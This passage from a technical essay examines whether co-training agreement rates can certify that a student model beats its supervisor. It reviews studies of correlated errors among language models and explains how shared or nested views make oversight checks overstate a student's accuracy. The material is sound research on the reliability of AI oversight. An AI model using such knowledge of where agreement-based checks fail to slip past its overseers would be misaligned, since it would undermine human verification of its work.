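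| Sentence structure | Type of parser | 74.4 | 76.9 | 74.3 |
| Coreference, first test collection | Invented division of features | 55.5 | 60.1 | 64.1 |

The baseline for names labels every name an organisation. Co-training clearly beat the rival method twice, both times with programs that read the same sentences. In the only row with natural views, separating the views made no measurable difference.

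### A language model's answers as one view

In *Co-training Improves Prompt-based Learning for Large Language Models*, Lang, Agrawal and colleagues (2022) replaced hand-made rules and small taggers with a large language model. They turned each of a few labelled examples into its own prompt for GPT-3. The first view was the probabilities that GPT-3 gave to various answer words. The second was the internal representation of the same text in DeBERTa, a much smaller pretrained model.

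The classifier on the first view was a small network that learned how much weight to give each prompt. Its starting values corrected for prompts that favour one answer regardless of the question. Lang and colleagues measured that bias by giving GPT-3 an input with no content, such as "N/A", and checking which answer it favoured. The two classifiers then took turns training on each other's most confident labels, using a larger share of the examples each round. In a second version, the first classifier was T0, whose weights were available. Lang and colleagues kept those weights fixed and trained only a block of 40,960 numbers placed in front of the input.

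Repeated co-training consistently improved performance, including on some datasets that had been difficult for prompting. Lang and colleagues describe their views as "highly dependent", yet the models often became more accurate than the labels they were trained on. When Lang and colleagues selected labels by confidence, they assumed that every class makes up at least 1% of the data to keep any class from disappearing from the training set, a problem Collins and Singer had also faced.

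Later work has often used a single view, as in the experiments of Burns and colleagues and the expansion theory that Lang and Sontag helped develop.

### Checking the assumptions with few labels

Du and colleagues devised a way to measure co-training's two assumptions when labels are plentiful. For sufficiency, they train a classifier on each view and a third on both together, then record how far the least accurate of the three falls below 100%. For independence, they try to predict each feature of one view from all the features of the other, within one class at a time. If the views are independent within each class, these predictions can't be more accurate than always guessing the feature's most common value. The measure of dependence is the largest margin by which any of them is more accurate.

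On the web-page data, the sufficiency shortfall was 12 points and the independence margin was 15. Du and colleagues consider both rather small and use them to explain why co-training works there. But a margin of 15 points means that, within a class, something in one view helps to predict something in the other, so by this measure the views in the original experiment were not strictly independent.

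They then turned to 30 standard datasets, most of them tables of records such as medical measurements and credit applications, and randomly divided the features of each 20 times. Co-training did significantly better than training on the labelled data alone in 137 of the 600 divisions, made no significant difference in 331 and did harm in 132. The average independence margin was 16 points where it helped and 30 where it harmed, so less dependence went with better results. Co-training always helped when the shortfall was below 8 points and the margin below 22. Only divisions of two datasets met both conditions, and the web pages did not, because their shortfall was 12 points.

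Du and colleagues next searched for good divisions using the labels of the whole dataset. With their best search, co-training improved results on 13 datasets and worsened them on one. People turn to co-training when they have few labels, so the researchers repeated the search using only the small training sets, which had between 3 and 18 examples each. Co-training then improved results on 8 datasets and worsened them on 5.

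The search failed because its measurements were unreliable with so few labels. The independence margin came out at about zero on 28 of the 30 datasets, because no classifier can learn to predict one feature from the others with only a handful of examples. Almost any pair of views would pass such a test. The same thing happened with an artificial dataset built from two views that were sufficient and independent. Given 1,000 labelled examples, the search recovered the two views except for one misplaced feature, but given 20, it returned a mixture of both, again with a margin of zero. For certification, this is more worrying than a test that gives no answer, because a shortage of labels makes the views look independent.

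Even with plenty of labels, the margin can miss the dependence that spoils a certificate. In the refund example, the student is wrong about 20% of customers overall and about 31% of those the supervisor gets wrong. Suppose each view consists only of that classifier's answer. Whatever the supervisor answers, the best guess is still that the student is right, so knowing the answer doesn't improve the guess and the margin is zero. Yet the two-classifier formula understates the student's error by 7.5 points. In cases like this, the margin rises above zero only when the student repeats more than half of the supervisor's mistakes, which is also when the disagreement rate stops being a valid ceiling on the student's error. A margin of zero would therefore support the ceiling, but not a claim that the student is better than its supervisor.

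### Agreement compared with the true error

Co-training can raise accuracy whenever the labels the classifiers give each other are right often enough to be useful for training. Certifying a student also requires that the classifiers' mistakes show up as disagreements. Suppose two taggers disagree about a word, and one trains on the other's label. If they then agree, the disagreement rate falls by the same amount whether the wrong tagger learned the right answer or the right tagger learned the wrong one. A gain in accuracy is therefore no evidence that the agreement figures can be trusted.

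Clark and colleagues' taggers show how much the two can differ. The last two rows come from their longest runs, which used up to 417,000 unlabelled sentences.

| | Disagreement between taggers | TnT's error | C&C's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before co-training, 50 labelled sentences | 27% | 18.7% | 26.8% |
| After co-training, choosing sentences that raise agreement | 2% | 14.0% | 14.1% |
| After co-training, adding every new sentence | 1% | 14.6% | 14.6% |

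Before co-training, the disagreement rate was just high enough to be an upper bound on both taggers' error rates. Afterwards it was at most a seventh of either error rate. The run that ended with more agreement also ended with less accuracy. Choosing sentences for their effect on agreement can't have caused the fall in disagreement, since disagreement fell furthest in the last run, which didn't choose sentences that way.

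The taggers read the same words, so this is roughly what the theory predicts. There is little evidence that natural views do better. Collins and Singer's spelling and context rules gave the same label to 99.25% of the roughly 44,000 names that both sets labelled, while the final classifier was wrong on 8.7% of the test names. These figures aren't directly comparable, because both sets of rules had labelled only about half of the names and the test wasn't limited to those. But of 1,000 names that Collins and Singer picked at random and labelled by hand, 123 were not people, organisations or locations, so any label the rules gave such a name was wrong. The 8.7% error rate excludes these names. If they were as common among the names that both sets of rules labelled, at least 12% of the shared labels were wrong, although the rules disagreed on less than 1%. The agreement theorem doesn't cover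 this situation, because it assumes that every true class has its own label.

Blum and Mitchell did not publish how often their two final classifiers disagreed. The page classifier was wrong on 6.2% of pages and the link classifier on 11.6%. If their errors had been unrelated, both would have been wrong on about 0.7% of pages, and they would have disagreed on about 16%. That disagreement rate would have been a valid upper bound on each classifier's error rate. The bound would have failed for the link classifier only if both had been wrong on more than 3.1% of pages, which is half of the pages the page classifier got wrong. Blum and Mitchell could have checked this on the 263 test pages they had already labelled.

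The nearest thing to a direct test of whether the two views err independently is the later work of Platanios, Blum and Mitchell on NELL, whose classifiers divide the evidence into spelling and context much as Collins and Singer did. Error estimates that assumed independence were much further from the true rates than those that allowed for dependence. The second method also used a fourth classifier, which may explain some of the difference, but the result also suggests that errors overlap even when one classifier uses only the name and another only its surroundings.

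## Whether language models can be given separate views

The agreement theorem requires only that the two models' inputs be independent given the label. It puts no condition on what the models learned beforehand, so it does not rule out language models that learned from much the same text and often from one another's output. This shared training makes them look like a harder case than NELL, whose classifiers made some of the same mistakes although one used only a name and another only the text around it.

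### Why shared pretraining does no harm by itself

A trained language model, like a trained student, is a fixed function of its input, so if two models' inputs are independent given the label, their answers are too. This holds even if the models come from one company or are the same model used twice.

Suppose two models both take sarcasm literally because they share pretraining, and one reads customers' emails while the other reads transcripts of their phone calls. Customers who are sarcastic in emails tend to be sarcastic on the phone too, so the models will often misjudge the same customers. If sarcasm in emails were unrelated to sarcasm on the phone, the models would still have the same weakness, but they would misjudge the same customer only by chance.

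*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) argues that language models share so much (training text, benchmarks, synthetic data, alignment procedures) that their errors can depend on each other in any way. Dawid and Skene's method then can't recover the error rates, and the data only narrow them to a range. This is right for a panel of models that all read the same question, but it wouldn't apply to models with independent inputs.

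Some less obvious inputs also have to be separate. A model given the first half of a document may remember the second half from pretraining, so the examples must be new to both models. The order of the answer options matters too. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) looked at which questions several models got wrong and traced most of the pattern to a preference for particular answer letters. Two models that both prefer option B and see the options in the same order will tend to get the same questions wrong, even if their views are otherwise separate. Shuffling the options separately for each model prevents this.

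### What two views of one answer have in common

For a student that writes code or answers questions, the label is usually a single bit: the answer is correct or it isn't. Independence given such a label is a very strong condition. It means that everything the two views have in common passes through the label, so the information they share can't exceed the information in the label:

$$I(x_1; x_2) \le H(y) \le 1 \text{ bit}.$$

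Suppose the answers come from 16 equally common school subjects, and either view is enough to recognise the subject. The views then share at least four bits of information, so they can't be independent given a one-bit label. They will usually share the author, language and difficulty of the question too. It's hard to imagine a view that contains enough information to judge an answer without revealing what the answer is about.

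A matching test can detect whether two views share information beyond the label. In each trial, a person sees the phone calls of two customers who both want a refund, along with an email from one of them, and guesses which customer wrote it. If the views are independent given the label, the guesses will be right half the time on average. With 200 trials, a success rate of 60% is 2.8 standard errors above chance. The test needs true labels, and a failure to match the pairs is only weak evidence of independence, since a better matcher might succeed.

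A successful match doesn't settle the matter either, because a certificate needs only the errors to be independent. If the two views share only the subject beyond the label, the covariance of their errors within a class equals the covariance of the two classifiers' error rates across subjects. This is zero if either classifier errs equally often in every subject. In the refund example, both error rates rose from 5% for clear customers to 35% for confused ones, which was enough to produce a false certificate. I expect language models to behave more like the refund example, since a question that is hard for one classifier tends to be hard for the other.

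### Sorting examples by topic and difficulty

If the shared cause is visible, we can sort the examples by it and treat each group separately. In the refund example, the classifiers disagree on 9.5% of the clear customers and 45.5% of the confused ones. Given the supervisor's error rate in each group, the two-classifier formula recovers the student's true error rates of 5% and 35%, which average to the true overall rate of 20%.

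The number of true labels required grows with the number of groups. Fifty topics at three levels of difficulty make 150 groups. If the supervisor's error in a group is 20%, estimating it to within a standard error of 4 percentage points takes about 100 true labels, so using the formula would take about 15,000. Scoring the student directly takes a few hundred.

The upper bound on error takes fewer examples to establish. If it holds in every group, the student's overall error is at most the overall disagreement rate, and we only need to check that the margin is positive in each group. With a disagreement rate of 30%, this takes about 120 unlabelled examples per predicted label in each group, or 36,000 in total, compared with 110 without any sorting. But we also need to check in each group that the labels aren't swapped, because two models can share a misconception about one topic and be wrong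 about most of it. Using three true labels per group for this check takes 450 labels in total, which is enough to measure a 10% error rate directly with a standard error of 1.4 points. Without these labels, we would have to assume that the supervisor is right more often than not in every group, including the hardest.

Sorting questions may also miss what makes them hard for a model. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine language models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. The models' majority vote was right 72% of the time, whereas independent voters with the same error patterns would have reached about 94%. Sorting the questions into three levels by how much the people had disagreed explained only 6.8% of the gap, and using ten levels explained 13.5%.

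Hossain and colleagues tried something similar with frontier models, using the mistakes of smaller models to adjust for difficulty. The adjustment left the average correlation between the frontier models' errors at 0.47 on RewardBench, a set of pairs of chatbot replies in which one reply is known to be better, and lowered it from 0.42 to 0.38 on a set of safety comparisons.

Sorting documents into finer groups eventually stops helping. With one document per group, each classifier gives a constant answer within the group, so independence holds trivially. But each classifier is then always right or always wrong in that group, and we can't tell which from their agreement.

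### Four ways of separating the inputs

A separation into views must meet three conditions. Each view must be sufficient, or nearly sufficient, to predict the label. The two views' errors must be independent within each class. The certificate must apply to the student as people will use it.

| How the inputs differ | Sufficient? | Independent errors? | Covers the student in use? |
|---|---|---|---|
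| Parts of one document | For tone or topic, often; for correctness, rarely | Rarely, because one author wrote both parts | Only if it keeps reading one part |
| Different media or sources | Depends on the task | Sometimes, if no common cause affects both | Only if it keeps using one source |
| Different evidence about one piece of work | Partly | Partly, because subtle faults escape both | Yes, if the other evidence stays hidden from it |
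| Different models or prompts, same input | As sufficient as the input | Nothing in the design makes them so | Yes |

### Splitting a document

Splitting each text in two is the easiest method, and it can work for properties that run through the whole of it. Either half of a restaurant review usually shows whether the reviewer liked the food. But a reviewer who jokes in the first half will probably joke in the second, so models reading different halves may make the same mistake.

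Correctness is usually not spread out like that. Suppose half the mathematical proofs in a set contain one false step, which is equally likely to be in either half of the proof. One reader checks one half of each proof, a second reader checks the other half, and each spots any false step in the half they see. Each reader accepts half of the faulty proofs, so each is wrong on 25% of all proofs. They disagree on every faulty proof, so the disagreement rate is 50% and the upper bound is useless. Yet rejecting a proof whenever either reader objects would give no errors. The readers' errors are negatively dependent, since exactly one of them misses the false step in each faulty proof.

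Two readers who each see half of a proof can both miss an error that shows only when the halves are compared. If page 2 defines a symbol one way and page 9 uses it another way, neither half contains a mistake on its own, so both readers wrongly agree that the proof is correct.

### Different media or sources

Text and images, or a written report and a sensor reading, are closer to Blum and Mitchell's original idea. In the multimodal framework of Pan and Woodard, one classifier might read a document while the other sees the image that goes with it. Each round of training moves the weaker classifier's expected error towards the stronger one's:

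$$\mathbb{E}[\epsilon_1'] \le (1-\alpha)\,\epsilon_1 + \alpha\,\epsilon_2, \qquad \epsilon_2 < \epsilon_1,$$

where $\alpha$ is some number above 0 and at most 1. Their explanation of the inequality relies on the assumed independence of the two media, which keeps the stronger classifier's mistakes from matching the weaker one's, and their illustration of how the error shrinks comes from a simulation.

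Whether the assumption is reasonable depends on how the two views came about. An editor who chooses a photograph for an article has read the article, so a misleading story tends to get a misleading picture. Readings from two instruments that different people installed for different purposes have fewer causes in common. But we have to look for common causes case by case, because even a picture and a text can share them.

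Sufficiency can also fail. An image of a protest may show that people gathered, but not whether the article gives the right date. A classifier that sees only the image can then do little better than guess, so a low bound on its error is impossible.

### Different evidence about one piece of work

With computer code, one model can read the program while another sees only what happens when it runs. This is more promising than splitting the text, because the two models can catch different faults, such as a security hole that no test triggers or a crash that the first model overlooked.

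Reading a program and testing it can still miss the same bugs, because some bugs are harder to find by either method. Suppose half of all faulty programs have an obvious bug and half have a subtle one. The reader misses 10% of the obvious bugs and 50% of the subtle ones, and the tests miss 5% and 60%. Even if the misses are independent within each kind of bug, about 15% of faulty programs get past both methods, compared with about 10% if the misses were independent overall. The correlation between the misses is about 0.26.

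The person who reads the program and the person who writes the tests may also rely on the same specification. If it says "sort the customers by date", and both think this means oldest first when the client wanted newest first, they will both accept programs that sort in the wrong order. Taking the expected results directly from the client would remove this shared input. Letting the test-writer read the program first would add a different one, because tests written that way tend to repeat the assumptions in the program.

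The restriction can suit the student's job. For example, a student that reviews code before anyone runs it has no test results anyway, so a certificate based on comparing its reviews with test results covers its ordinary use.

### Different models or prompts on the same input

Running two models on the same text does not give them separate views. If $x_1 = x_2$, the inputs are independent given the label only when all examples of a class are identical. The two models' errors might still be uncorrelated, but we could only find that out by measuring them.

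Some recent work on images uses two different models to provide the two views. *TRiCo* (He, Song and colleagues, 2025) passes each image through two pretrained encoders, programs that turn an image into a list of numbers. The encoders, DINOv2 and MAE, learned from images by different methods. Two small classifiers, one per encoder, then train on each other's labels. He and colleagues say that the differences in design and pretraining make the two outputs "approximately conditionally independent given the label". They infer this from how the encoders were built and don't measure the dependence. The inference fails because both outputs describe the same image, including its background, lighting and camera angle. If they were nearly independent given the label, they would share little more information than the label carries, which is at most 10 bits for 1,000 possible labels. Two good descriptions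 of one photograph share far more.

With 4,000 labelled images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, their method reached 96.3% accuracy, against 95.1% for the best rival method they compared. This gain is not evidence that the encoders' outputs are independent, because co-training also raised accuracy in the 2022 experiments with GPT-3, where the views were highly dependent.

### When the supervisor sees part of what the student sees

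A person who supervises a language model often reads less than the model does. For example, the model might read a whole legal file while the person reads a summary of it. These views are not separate, because the supervisor's view is nested inside the student's. If the student's input is $x_2 = (x_1, z)$, where $x_1$ is the supervisor's input and $z$ is the additional material, the student can learn to predict the supervisor's mistakes and copy them.

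Misleading summaries might cause the supervisor to get 20 of every 100 files wrong. If the student repeats 8 of those mistakes and makes 14 others, its true error is 22%, but the two-classifier formula gives 10%.

The problem persists even if the summary is a separate document, because a student that reads the whole file can still work out roughly what the summary contains. To get independent views, we would have to remove the supervisor's evidence and anything that reveals it from the student's input, while leaving enough to judge the case.

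### How often language models make the same mistakes

Several teams have measured how strongly language models' errors correlate when the models read the same input. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which were five small open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), each with two styles of prompt. Among three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5), the average correlation was 0.56 on RewardBench and 0.60 on safety comparisons. For pairs of one frontier model and one small model, it was 0.07.

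In Kohli's panel, the average correlation was between 0.33 and 0.39 on three language tasks and 0.44 on RewardBench. *SynthAVE* (2026), which is about automatically labelling products for online shops, reports an average of 0.36 across 21 combinations of model and prompt.

Changing the prompt hardly reduces the correlation between models. Kohli reworded the instructions, reversed the order of the labels and made the models' answers more random, and the correlation stayed between 0.39 and 0.40. Asking the models to reason step by step raised it to 0.46. In Hossain and colleagues' main test, judges given different styles of prompt were as correlated as judges given the same style.

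Choosing models from different families has had mixed results. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. Kohli found a difference of only 0.05, and each of the three most correlated pairs in that panel combined models from different companies.

The correlation also seems to grow as models improve. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested 130 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. They divided the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model's mistakes with those of models in the same group from other developers. The mistakes were more similar in the more accurate groups. Harder questions raised the similarity only slightly, and a preliminary analysis suggests that switching to a different architecture may not be enough to reduce it.

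Goel and colleagues use their own measure of similarity, which takes account of the models' confidence and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. With two possible answers and no confidence scores, it reduces to an older measure called error consistency:

$$k = \frac{2c}{e_W(1-e_S) + e_S(1-e_W)}.$$

When the two error rates are equal, $k$ equals the error correlation, so the tipping point, where the student's error equals the supervisor's, is the same on both scales (0.19 in the earlier example). The figures for multiple-choice questions can't be converted this way, because those questions have more than two answers.

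*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Across 349 models and 12,032 questions, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Across 71 models on another leaderboard, it was 60%, compared with 33% at random. These rates are the share of joint mistakes that an agreement check would miss. They aren't error correlations, because they leave out how often both models are wrong. If two models are both wrong on 10% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, the check would miss mistakes on 6% of all questions.

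The share is even higher on Colombian law. According to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, and compared the ratings with those of people. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the differences from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. If these differences are normally distributed and each model's 20% most inflated ratings count as errors, the two models' errors would have a correlation of about 0.41.

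The true correlations may be lower than these figures because the reference answers contain mistakes. Suppose two models each disagree with the reference on 8% of examples, including 3% where the reference is wrong and both models are right. Their measured correlation would be about 0.36 even if their real mistakes were independent. The effect is smaller for weak models. When Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of the reference labels, the average correlation among their ten small judges rose only from 0.21 to 0.23.

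People seem to be less correlated with each other than models are. Kohli's estimates for the human annotators correspond to correlations of about 0.08 to 0.16, assuming panels of ten people. A certificate with a human supervisor would depend on the correlation between a person and a model, which may differ from the correlations among people and among models.

### What these correlations do to a certificate

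Two equally accurate models with any positive error correlation disagree on less than $2e_W(1-e_W)$ of the examples. If we assumed their errors were independent, we would take disagreement below this threshold to mean that the student is better. With enough data, we would therefore always conclude that the student is better, whichever model we called the student.

The next table shows the highest error rate a student can have and still pass, assuming the supervisor errs on 20% of examples and each classifier errs equally often in both classes. The correlations are the measured averages.

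| Error correlation | Where it was measured | Students pass if their error is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Independent views, for comparison | 20% |
| 0.07 | One frontier model and one small model | 24% |
| 0.21 | Ten judges built from small models | 33% |
| 0.33 | Nine judges from seven families, on a task with two answers | 42% |

The low correlation between frontier models and small ones is encouraging, because a weak supervisor and a strong student are such a pair. On RewardBench, the small models erred on about 34% of the pairs and the frontier models on about 11%. With a correlation of 0.07, below the tipping point of 0.21, they would disagree on 35%. The rule would correctly rank the frontier model first, but the formula would put its error at 4.5%, less than half the true figure.

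But those frontier models hadn't trained on the small models' labels. A student trained on its supervisor's labels for the same inputs can pick up the supervisor's mistakes. Goel and colleagues trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from models with 1 to 3 billion. On examples where the supervisor was wrong and a student trained on true answers was right, the student trained on the supervisor's labels was right only 72% of the time. Students also improved more on tasks where their mistakes had differed more from the supervisor's before training, so similar mistakes make a student harder to improve as well as harder to check.

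The upper bound on error still holds at higher correlations. For two equally accurate models, the limit on the correlation is 0.375 when each has an error of 20% and 0.49 when each has an error of 2%. Many of the measured correlations are within the limit, but the best models exceed it. The three frontier models from different companies erred on 8% of the RewardBench pairs, for which the limit is 0.46, and their correlation was 0.56. Two such models would disagree on only about 6.5% of pairs, which is less than their 8% error. On the safety comparisons, they would disagree on 16% and each be wrong on 29%.

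Treating one model's answers as the truth biases estimates of other models' accuracy, as happens with diagnostic tests. Kim and colleagues used accurate models to grade the others and found that each judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models and understated that of stronger ones.

### The student in use

Suppose we find two independent views and certify a student that sees only one of them. The certificate covers only the student's answers on that view. People will want to give the student the full input, because more evidence ought to make it more accurate, but it may then give different answers.

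An ideal reasoner can't be hurt by extra evidence, but a trained model can. Take a student that listens to phone calls and errs on 10% of customers, and a supervisor that reads emails and errs on 20%, with independent errors. Now let the student read the emails too, and suppose it reads them just as the supervisor does. The two sources conflict on 26% of customers. If the student sides with the email in half of these conflicts at random, it is wrong on

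$$2\% + \tfrac12 \times 26\% = 15\%$$

of all customers, where the 2% are those that both sources get wrong. Its error has risen from 10% to 15%, while its disagreement with the supervisor has fallen from 26% to 13%. The upper bound now claims an error of at most 13%, which is false. Someone who watched only the agreement rate would think that the extra evidence had helped.

Further training on the supervisor's labels with the full input could make this worse. In one comparison from Li and Cai, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in both of two worlds, but the student's is 6 in the world where it can represent the larger part of their errors and 3 in the other. A student that sees only the calls can't represent mistakes that depend on the wording of an email until it is also given the emails.

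The simplest solution is to keep the student restricted to one view. The certificate then remains valid, but the student must do without whatever accuracy the other view would have added. If the student is a language model that can search files or the web, this also means preventing it from looking up the other view.

Another solution is to combine the views outside the models, using a fixed rule whose error we can calculate. Steinhardt and Liang's three-view method can check some of these combinations, but it requires an additive score, which a language model that reads all the evidence in one prompt doesn't have.

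Reserving the separate evidence for checking seems better to me. The supervisor and the student can both read the full input, while a third classifier reads something that neither of them sees. We then rank the supervisor and the student by their agreement with the third classifier, under the same conditions as before, and the result applies to the student as people use it. The third classifier's evidence must stay hidden from both of them even after the check.

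In some tasks, withholding evidence from the student doesn't make its decisions worse, because the evidence arrives too late to inform them. A model that decides which machines need repair can't know which ones will break down next month, but we can find out a month later. During the check, nobody should act on the student's answers, because repairing a machine changes whether it breaks down. Even then, the student and the later evidence can both miss a fault for a common reason. For example, a fault that shows no early signs may also take longer than a month to cause a breakdown.

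### Where the approach has its best chance

The method has better prospects when there are more than two possible labels. A label chosen from 10,000 product codes can carry about 13 bits, so it accounts for more of what two views have in common. Two wrong answers are also less likely to match than with only two labels, where they always match.

Handwritten cheques are a good example, because people write the amount once in figures and once in words. Suppose the supervisor reads the figures and the student reads the words, and each misreads 4% of cheques. Because of poor handwriting and bad scans, both misread the same 2% of cheques, compared with 0.16% if their errors were independent. That is a correlation of 0.48, higher than most of those measured between language models. But a smudge that turns a 3 into an 8 in the figures is unlikely to turn "three" into "eight" in the words. If the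 two wrong readings match in 1 out of 100 of the cheques that both misread, agreement hides mistakes on only 0.02% of all cheques.

| | Share of cheques |
|---|---|
| The two readings differ | 5.98% |
| They agree on the right amount | 94% |
| They agree on a wrong amount | 0.02% |

The 6% disagreement rate is a valid upper bound on the student's 4% error despite the strong correlation. If a person checks the cheques on which the readings differ, that corrects almost all of the errors. The student also does no more than it was certified to do, since it reads only the words.

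Language models do many jobs like this, such as copying totals from invoices that someone can compare with bank payments, or transcribing interviews that have separate notes. The two records must come from different processes. If a clerk typed the bank payment by copying the invoice, a misprint on the invoice will be in both. The mistakes must also be spread across different wrong answers. Having many possible answers doesn't guarantee this, as the 87% figure for legal questions shows. A few hundred audit labels on examples where the two records agree can check for both problems, unless the claimed error rate is as low as one in 1,000.
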